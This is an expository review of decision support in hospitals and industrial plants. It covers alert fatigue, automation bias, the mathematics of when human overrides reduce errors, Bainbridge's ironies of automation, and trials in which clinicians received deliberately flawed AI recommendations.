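# Context-aware decision support in hospitals and industry, and the limits of human override

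## What these systems do and what it means to override them

A decision support system is software that gives a person a warning, prediction or recommendation to use in a decision. Hospitals run it inside the electronic health record, where it checks prescriptions against the patient's allergies and other medicines, or estimates which patients are likely to deteriorate. Refineries, power stations and mines run it in control rooms and vehicles, where it compares sensor readings with set limits. In most of these places, a doctor, nurse or operator makes the decision and can usually override the software, which means rejecting its recommendation or going ahead despite its warning. Designers and lawmakers often rely on this power to protect against faulty software, although laws define it in different ways.

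### From a sign to an outcome

Suppose a patient's record lists a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, and a doctor on a busy admissions shift orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The software compares the order with the allergy list and shows a warning. The doctor concludes that the danger is real and orders an antibiotic from a different class, so the patient avoids the reaction that amoxicillin would have caused.

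Suppose a tank at a chemical plant is filling while its outlet valve is shut. The level passes a set limit and an alarm sounds in the control room. The operator picks it out from the other alarms on the panel, works out that liquid is entering the tank and none is leaving, and stops the feed pump before the tank overflows.

Both events involve the same five steps: the system detects a sign, the person notices the output, judges it and acts on it, and the outcome changes. Safety improves only if every step succeeds. At the plant, the level sensor may stick. The operator may be looking at another screen, or may take the alarm for an instrument fault. The pump may not respond to the stop button, or the operator may press it after the tank has begun to spill.

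Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*, describes a chain of events for health software. A clinician interacts with the system, receives information, changes a decision and alters the care, and the patient's outcome changes. Each step leads to the next only with some probability, so the probabilities multiply. In an invented example, if each of the five links held 90% of the time, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time. If people noticed only half the warnings and the other links stayed at 90%, the chain would hold about 33% of the time. Better software that detected 99% of dangers would then raise that only to about 36%.

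Coiera also defines the value of information as the expected utility of the choice a person makes with it minus the expected utility of the choice they would make without it. Expected utility is how good each possible result would be, weighted by its probability. Information that doesn't change a decision has zero value, so a correct warning about a danger the doctor has already dealt with adds nothing and still takes time to read.

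Success early in the chain therefore does not establish success at the end. Health services have often measured only the early part. Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, reviewed 22 studies of shared electronic records in emergency and other unplanned care. Many of the studies included figures for how often clinicians opened the records. Bowden and Coiera concluded that the evidence of benefit to patients was weak, "largely because it has not been sought".

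The chain can pass on errors as well as benefits. If the software warns against a drug the patient needs, and the doctor notices, believes and obeys the warning, the patient goes without the drug. Judging is the link at which a person can stop an output, whether it is wrong or right.

### What context adds to a fixed rule

A fixed rule gives the same output whenever its condition is true. In the amoxicillin example, the rule might be to warn whenever the ordered drug belongs to the same family as a drug on the allergy list. It would still produce the warning if the patient had taken two courses of amoxicillin without any reaction since the allergy entry. A context-aware system uses information about the particular patient, plant or moment to determine whether to give the person a message, when to give it and what it should contain. It could check the record of past doses and suppress the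 warning. In a plant, it might hold back a low-flow alarm while the pump is off for maintenance.

Hospital records suggest that this change would matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers every drug-allergy alert that prescribers received in 2023 at a large teaching hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts, which averaged about eleven for each patient concerned. Fewer than one alert in ten involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest arose because the ordered drug shared a class or a broader allergen group with the listed one, as codeine and morphine do. In 70% of cases the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

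Masud and colleagues propose silencing many of these alerts, but they did not test how this would affect patients. A past dose does not fully prove tolerance. The reaction may have been late, mild or unrecorded, and some drugs, such as vancomycin, can cause a reaction in a patient who tolerated them earlier. A broad fixed rule mostly errs by warning too often, but a system that uses context to filter its warnings can also withhold one that the patient needed. For doubtful cases, Masud and colleagues suggest that the software show the history of tolerance beside the order without interrupting the prescriber.

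### Lapses of perception and situation awareness

Much of the case for such software rests on the limits of human attention. A perceptual lapse is a failure to notice an available sign because of inattention, fatigue, overload or looking elsewhere. The two best-known forms are declining vigilance, in which a person watching for rare signals misses more of them as time passes, and inattentional blindness, in which a person fails to see something in plain view while attending to another task. For example, a nurse concentrating on an infusion pump may not notice a change in the breathing of the patient directly in front of her.

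People can look at the right information and still not take it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites human-factors experiments in which some people followed wrong computer advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. The researchers called this "looking but not seeing".

Software that guards against lapses can lose its effect when people miss its warnings, just as they miss other signs. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and one described alerts as "part of the furniture".

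Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the standard account, the American engineer Mica Endsley calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. Every primary study examined in a 2026 review, *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, relied on her 1995 definition. In perception, the plant operator sees that the tank is nearly full and the outlet valve is shut. In comprehension, the operator puts these facts together and understands that the liquid has no way out. In projection, the operator foresees that the tank will overflow in about ten minutes.

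*An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations* applies these levels to operators of offshore and other process plants. These operators pursue several goals at once under stress, and poor situation awareness makes them slower to identify a problem, diagnose it and find a solution.

Endsley's levels help distinguish systems that look alike. A high-level alarm supports perception and leaves the rest to the operator. A message that the tank has inflow, no outflow and ten minutes to spare supports all three levels, and may save time when time is short. But an operator who relies on the message has done less of the reasoning, and may be less able to catch the error if a faulty valve sensor has given the software a wrong reading.

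### Degrees of human power over an output

Systems differ in how much they leave to the person. The weakest intervention is a passive display, such as a line of coloured text beside a drug order. The prescriber can carry on without responding to it or even seeing it.

A soft stop is a warning that interrupts the user, who can dismiss it and carry on, sometimes after giving a reason. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes the usual version, in which the user need only acknowledge the message. The added effort is small, but it can affect behaviour. Some of the doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed thought that having to give a reason made them at least skim an important alert. Limongi (2026), in the nursing editorial *Deciding with the machine*, objects that having to justify every disagreement makes agreeing with the machine the easier choice.

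A hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass without someone else's approval. For example, the computer might block an order for a dangerous dose until the doctor has spoken to a pharmacist. Writers use the term inconsistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any prompt that the prescriber must answer before going on, which would include many warnings that other authors call soft stops. The difference matters when comparing results, because typing a reason is much easier than persuading a colleague.

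Some systems go further than a hard stop and act automatically, without anyone reviewing the action. In the tank example, a separate switch might close the inlet valve when the level gets very high, whatever the operator thinks. This prevents failures caused by the operator missing or misjudging the problem, but it also removes the chance for a person to see that the switch is faulty.

Filtering can also amount to automatic action. When a context-aware system withholds an allergy warning, the prescriber still has full control over the order but no say in whether the warning appears, because there is no output to accept or reject. A hospital can audit such decisions afterwards.

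### Right and wrong overrides

A person who overrides an alert may be right or wrong to do so. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared as passive text. The reviewers counted an override if a doctor left the order unchanged, or withdrew it and re-entered it within 48 hours. They judged 340 of the 355 overrides justified. In the other 15, the alert suited the patient and the doctor should have followed it.

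Only 28 of the 382 alerts were right for the patient, a positive predictive value of about 7%. Park and colleagues drew their sample from 20 different alerts that doctors often overrode, so this share is weak evidence about alerts in general. The reviewers rated the doctors' responses independently, agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, and settled their differences by discussion.

Even so, the figures show why a count of overrides cannot reveal how carefully people consider alerts. A doctor who weighed each alert carefully would have overridden nearly all of them, almost as many as a doctor who dismissed every alert unread and missed the 28 that mattered.

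### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to appropriate alerts after exposure to too many alerts, or too many useless ones. An override is a sign of fatigue only if the person would have responded better without that exposure. Newton and colleagues found that fatigue could affect doctors at different points. Sometimes they did not notice an alert, sometimes they recognised its layout or title and cancelled it from habit, and sometimes they tried to interpret it but found the effort too great. They complained of repetition, irrelevance and several alerts arriving together, but the number of alerts alone rarely troubled them. Some alerts that they dismissed at once had still prompted a useful thought. For reasons like these, Newton and colleagues reject override rates as a sufficient measure of fatigue, whereas *Integrating clinical decision support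 systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another 2026 paper, treats raised override rates as part of fatigue itself.

Alarm fatigue is a related complaint about the sounds of bedside monitors. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish monitor alarms from decision-support alerts because the two come from different sources and call for different responses. Findings about one may therefore not apply to the other.

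Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output too much weight relative to other available information. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, which is a commission error, or to fail to act because the system gave no warning, which is an omission error. The names can mislead in prescribing, where a doctor who withholds a safe drug because of a false alert has made a commission error, and one who prescribes a dangerous drug because no alert appeared has made an omission error. Lyell and colleagues observed both kinds among medical students using a simulated prescribing system.

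Overriding a system directly remedies commission errors, because the person can reject the bad advice, but it helps much less with omission errors, where there is no advice to reject. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue that when a trusted system flags nothing, clinicians assume nothing is wrong. They give the example of software that finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. A hospital can require radiologists to record their own opinion before they see what the software has flagged. If that rule applies only to flagged images, it does not help patients whose nodules are among the 5% that the software misses. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

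Alert fatigue leads users to give the system too little weight, while automation bias leads them to give it too much. Limongi describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, dismisses a sepsis warning by reflex, and another, new to the job, who delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system has flagged nothing. The same person could make both mistakes in one shift, clicking past familiar warnings and feeling reassured when none appear.

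Fixing one problem can therefore make the other worse. Fewer and more accurate alerts should reduce fatigue, but they may also make people more likely to obey the remaining alerts and to assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears. Newton and colleagues raise this possibility for alerts based on artificial intelligence, which none of their interviewees appeared to have used. Making a warning harder to dismiss may protect patients from careless overrides, but it may also stop doctors from correcting the system's mistakes.

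Evaluating these systems requires evidence on whether the added context reduces harm compared with a fixed rule or no system. It also requires evidence on whether letting people reject the output reduces harm further, compared with the same system when they cannot reject it.

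## What theory predicts about alerts, attention and the right to reject

Signal detection theory describes how well a detector separates signals from background noise. The detector may be software checking prescriptions or a nurse listening for a change in a patient's breathing. A hit is a warning about a real hazard, a miss is a hazard that gets no warning, and a false alarm is a warning about a harmless case. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases for which it gives no warning.

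Much of this software calculates a score and warns when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. With better information, the software can catch more hazards and cause fewer false alarms, because the scores of hazardous and harmless cases are further apart.

The best threshold for a warning depends on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a hazard exceeds F/(F + M). A designer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should warn at any probability above 1%. This calculation treats each alert separately. If false alarms also make people less attentive to later warnings, F should include that harm as well as the few seconds it takes to dismiss an alert, and the threshold should be higher.

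### Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

Suppose software checks 1,000 drug orders, of which 10 are hazardous, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 9 of the hazardous orders and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Because safe orders far outnumber hazardous ones, a prescriber who sees an alert should expect it to be false, even though the software classifies 90% of orders correctly.

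Now suppose the software also uses the patient's history to hold back warnings that seem unnecessary, which raises specificity to 98% and lowers sensitivity to 88%. It then gives about 9 true alerts (8.8 on average) and 20 false ones, so the positive predictive value rises to about 31%. It also misses one more hazard in every 5,000 orders, or one for about every 400 false alerts removed.

If prescribers heeded every true alert under both versions, the fixed rule would prevent slightly more harm. But the context-aware version would prevent more if prescribers paid slightly more attention to its alerts. For example, if they heeded half the true alerts under the fixed rule, they would need to heed just over 51% under the context-aware version. Even with context, most alerts would be false if hazardous orders were rare enough. If only one order in 1,000 were hazardous, about 4% of the context-aware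 version's alerts would be true.

The example assumes that people who receive no warning decide as well as they would without any software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. On questions selected by the researchers, where nearly all the AI predictions were wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Replacing the predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left out needed treatments more often than they did without AI. A suppressed drug alert leaves no such message, so its effect may differ, but designers cannot assume that withholding an output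 has no effect on the decision.

### When the option to reject reduces errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a person overseeing software as a second detector, who reviews its output for mistakes. The reviewer has to find cues that something is wrong, and poor attention, motivation or training can make this harder.

Consider a choice between two actions, one right and one wrong, such as giving or withholding a drug. The software recommends one of them. Let e be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, w the chance that a person rejects a wrong one, and c the chance that a person rejects a right one. If people must accept every recommendation, the error rate is e. If they can reject it, they still accept some wrong recommendations and they reject some right ones:

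errors after review = e(1 − w) + (1 − e)c

This is lower than e only if e·w exceeds (1 − e)·c. In other words, people must correct more errors than they introduce.

A reviewer who rejects half of all wrong recommendations and a tenth of right ones can raise or lower the error rate, depending on how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong 10% of the time, review raises the error rate to 14%, but if it is wrong 30% of the time, review lowers the rate to 22%. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the software is wrong about 17% of the time.

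| Software's error rate (e) | Errors after review, if w = 50% and c = 10% | How many times larger than c must w be for review to help? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 18% | 4 |
| 10% | 14% | 9 |
| 5% | 12% | 19 |
| 1% | 10.4% | 99 |

The bar therefore rises as the software improves. A better system gives the reviewer fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

Reviewers who override the software every time they disagree with it make as many errors as they would without it, so they help only if they are more accurate than the software. A less accurate reviewer can still help by overriding only when they have information that the software lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but does not include the fact that he has just broken his leg.

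In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of the rule. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the person, and that when the two agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The pair then beats both the person and the AI if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases in which the person overrides it. They checked this against seven clinical datasets in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the four datasets where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors' overrides failed the condition and the pair did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, where the doctors were slightly more accurate, the pair beat both.

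Their counts are enough to calculate e, w and c. In one set, doctors judged the risk of bleeding from short endoscopy videos. The AI was wrong in 17% of cases, and the doctors rejected 49% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, so errors rose to 22%. In another, on bowel lesions, the AI was wrong in 27% of cases. Doctors rejected 42% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and errors fell to 20%. Review helped in the second set, even though doctors caught a smaller share of the wrong answers, because they rejected so few right ones. These were reading exercises, and the AI in the bleeding videos was simulated, so the rates may not apply to a busy ward.

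Telling people to be more sceptical will not necessarily help, because scepticism raises both w and c. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates a person's general readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It analyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, people rejected about 14 right AI answers and about 10 wrong ones in every 100 cases.

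More information about a recommendation does not always improve this ability either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the car's photographs and from its specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the cases were arranged so that agreement made the advice no more likely to be right. Visible disagreement did not change their decisions.

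### Unequal harms, shared errors and third options

The formula counts all errors equally. If accepting a wrong recommendation instead does A units of harm and rejecting a right one does R, review reduces harm when e·w·A exceeds (1 − e)·c·R. In the example where review raised errors from 10% to 14%, it would still reduce harm if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

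Dismissing a true hazard alert usually does more harm than heeding a false one. A patient whose doctor heeds a false allergy alert may receive a less suitable drug, while a patient whose doctor dismisses a true one may have a severe reaction. The fixed rule in the earlier example gives eleven false alerts for each true one, so almost any doctor who can dismiss alerts would make fewer errors than software that cancels every order it flags (a hard stop). But if dismissing a true alert does 100 times as much harm as heeding a false one, the doctor must be more than about 9 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a true one to do less harm than the software. With the context-aware version, which gives just over two false alerts for each true one, that threshold rises to about 44 times. Better filtering therefore strengthens the case for a hard stop, provided that the hazard is severe and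 heeding a false alert does little harm.

A reviewer and a system may also make the same mistakes. The formula still holds, but w will be low because the system's errors look right to the reviewer too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how the two sets of errors must relate for the person and the system together to do better than either alone. Current models did not meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tests, and prompts meant to make them err differently from people had little effect.

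Accurate evidence can mislead people who count it twice. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a particular blood result is four times as likely in those who have it. A doctor who sees the result should raise her estimate to about 31%. If software then flags the patient because of the same result, and she treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength, her estimate rises to 64%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of double counting. In the model, AI advice helps only if the benefit of its new information exceeds the harm people do by misusing it. When the AI's evidence overlaps moderately with theirs, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, but a stronger one can improve them. If the AI keeps improving while people use it no better, the AI alone eventually does better than the pair, so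 the standard people must meet to add value rises, as it did earlier under different assumptions.

Most real decisions also offer more than two options. A doctor who rightly rejects one antibiotic may choose another wrong one. If only half the rejections of wrong recommendations led to a right action, the reviewer who lowered errors from 30% to 22% would lower them only to 29.5%. But a doctor who doubts a recommendation can also order a test, watch the patient or ask a colleague, and some of these choices make a mistaken rejection less harmful.

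Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and the AI decided separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. Across their ten datasets, this would be about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than letting one person accept or reject the AI's advice. When there was a disagreement, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which few wards could provide at night.

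### Bainbridge's ironies

The formula treats w and c as fixed, but working with a system may change them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out the classic argument, mainly for industrial process plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

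Taking over from automation requires skills the operator has not been using. Someone who no longer controls a process by hand loses fine timing and may make the process swing back and forth around its target. Knowledge of unusual faults also fades without use, and the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there is no time for this.

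Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Keeping a log does not guarantee attention, because people can copy down readings without taking them in.

Judging the computer's decisions may be harder still. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no better standard for judging its output. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on simulators. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

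If Bainbridge is right, w falls as the software becomes more reliable. Review may still be useful, because growing trust should also reduce c. Suppose the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers reject only 20% of its wrong recommendations. Errors rise to 17% if reviewers still reject 10% of the right ones, but fall slightly, to 9.8%, if they reject only 2%. Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and did not measure w or c.

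*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her term to the profession that studies people at work. It argues that human factors engineers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. The formula shares this limitation because it counts accepted and rejected recommendations but does not account for an operator who resolves a situation the designers never considered.

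### Does more automation make failures worse?

Later researchers turned part of Bainbridge's argument into a testable claim. The degree of automation (DOA) is how much of the work a system does in gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but makes performance worse when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

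A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and supports the predicted trade-off. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. They also reduced situation awareness. These harms were most likely when a system went from interpreting information to choosing an action. For example, an alarm that reports a high tank level only interprets information, while software that tells the operator to stop the pump chooses an action.

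One of the 18 experiments, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, illustrates the pattern. People benefited most when the system carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions. When the system failed, the people it had relieved of this work recovered less well.

Most of the 18 experiments used students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators used a computerised procedure system with different degrees of automation. Higher degrees did not harm their handling of faults, and their situation awareness improved on the study's measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. In a reply to another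 critic, they also doubt that general laws can predict performance in such systems, and prefer to build design principles from observation.

Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to the simulator study. The fault was in a plant valve, while the procedure system kept working. The study did not measure routine performance. Its measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of touch with the process.

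The objection about the valve is the most serious, because a study in which the support system never fails cannot show how people cope when it does. Even so, laboratory results are not evidence about experienced crews. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect in real workplaces is still an open question.

### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.23. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, and 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better in content-creation tasks.

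*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the results of the same meta-analysis also depended on which party was stronger. Combinations of people and AI outperformed the stronger party by 0.46 when that was the people, and fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI. The override formula predicts this pattern, but the experiments varied too much in other ways to establish that mistaken overrides caused it. Combinations still outperformed people working alone by 0.64.

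Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but scored 0.35 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Removing outlying experiments reduced that gap to 0.20. People gained most from AI that was better than they were. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

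The loss was estimated from only 171 of the effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The comparison is also demanding, because in practice nobody may know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. Choosing the higher of two uncertain averages afterwards also slightly overstates the better performer's results. For a hospital that would never let software prescribe alone, the gain over unaided doctors may matter more. That gain supports giving doctors the software, but it does not show that their power to reject its output makes patients safer.

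### Predictions that the evidence can test

If useless alerts cause fatigue, filtering them out should increase the share of true alerts that people heed. Harm should then fall even if the filter misses a few more hazards. If people respond to true alerts no better than before, filtering may save time without making patients or workers safer.

Letting people reject the software's output should help most where the software is often wrong, and may do harm where it is accurate and the hazard is severe. The clearest test would compare the same system with and without that freedom, and count how many wrong and how many correct outputs people rejected. An override rate combines these two counts, so it cannot test the prediction.

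If Bainbridge was right, people should catch fewer of a system's errors after it has worked reliably for a long time. They should also perform worse when the system suddenly stops than people who have kept working without it. If the degree-of-automation claim is also right, both effects should be larger for systems that recommend an action than for those that only point out a sign.

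## Experiments in which the system gives wrong advice

On a ward, nobody knows at the time which of the software's recommendations are wrong, so it is hard to count how many wrong ones people reject. Experimenters avoid this problem by using written patient cases, or vignettes, for which they know the right answer. They attach correct advice to some cases and wrong advice to others, then ask clinicians to judge each case. Some experiments also include cases with no advice.

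The results are easy to misread without those unaided cases. Suppose clinicians get 70% of cases right on their own, 80% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points. An experiment that compared only correct and wrong advice would find a gap of 20 points, but half of that gap comes from the improvement with correct advice. Two prominent experiments, one on mammograms and one on doctors using ChatGPT, make only this comparison.

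### Early estimates and the mammogram experiment

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews research on the problem, with a focus on healthcare, and proposes counting the cases in which a person has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the rate in the reviewed studies was 6% to 11%. The same paper quotes a pooled estimate from *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20% would rise to about 25%.

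Human factors researchers had mostly linked automation bias to people doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks too, usually diagnosis, when the advice was hard to check. They also found that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

Dratsch and colleagues reported much larger effects in 2023, in an experiment that the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

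| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The experiment does not show how they would have rated those images without a suggestion. It also does not show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed, because every radiologist saw them.

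### Two trials with doctors trained to use AI

Training might protect doctors by teaching them to expect errors. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described their plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan with doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models (the text-generating software behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The trial's results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

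Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their ordinary reference sources and could also open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each vignette. Half of the doctors were offered the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a website that republishes trial registrations, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

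Three doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, marked the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

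These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If those three account for the whole difference, the errors lowered the score on them by about 28 points and the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis by about 37.

Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have without ChatGPT. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. But the errors substantially lowered the doctors' scores, even though the doctors had recent training, could ignore the advice and faced errors that a doctor should be able to spot.

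The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 72 doctors with AI training judged six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors for three of the vignettes. One group saw only these recommendations, while the other also received a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people as free to choose as before.

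The nudge had two parts. When a doctor opened a recommendation, the top of the panel showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test questions. Below that, a percentage and a traffic light showed how much confidence that recommendation deserved. According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software used the average to set the colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

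Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be quite small. Because the two parts always appeared together, the trial cannot show which one worked. The overall score also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting the flawed ones.

Besides reminding doctors to be careful, the traffic light gave them ratings from two other models, which are useful when those models can detect the error. However, the third rater was GPT-5.1, which had also written the recommendations. It might easily give a low rating to an error planted by a researcher but a high one to its own mistake. If the other two models made the same mistake, the light could turn green beside wrong advice. A trial using errors that GPT-5.1 made itself would test this.

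### Explanations

A clinician who can see the software's reasons might notice when they are bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested this idea with clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They judged two cases without AI, then six more with AI predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw an image explaining each prediction, and 231 saw only the predictions.

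AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Predictions from the ordinary model raised this to 75.9%, while those from a biased model lowered it to 61.7%. When explanations were added, accuracy rose to 77.4% with the ordinary model and 63.9% with the biased one, but the 2.2-point gain with the biased model was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased by a patient's demographic characteristics, so many may not have known what to look for.

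Clinicians in this experiment also assessed some cases unaided, so the help and the harm can be measured separately. When the models gave no explanations, clinicians gained 2.9 points with the ordinary model and lost 11.3 with the biased one. They would benefit overall only if the biased model advised on fewer than about one case in five.

Written explanations may work differently from images, and their format seems to matter. In a 2026 experiment described in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists a language model's suggestions with different kinds of explanation. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of alternative diagnoses, a format radiologists know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

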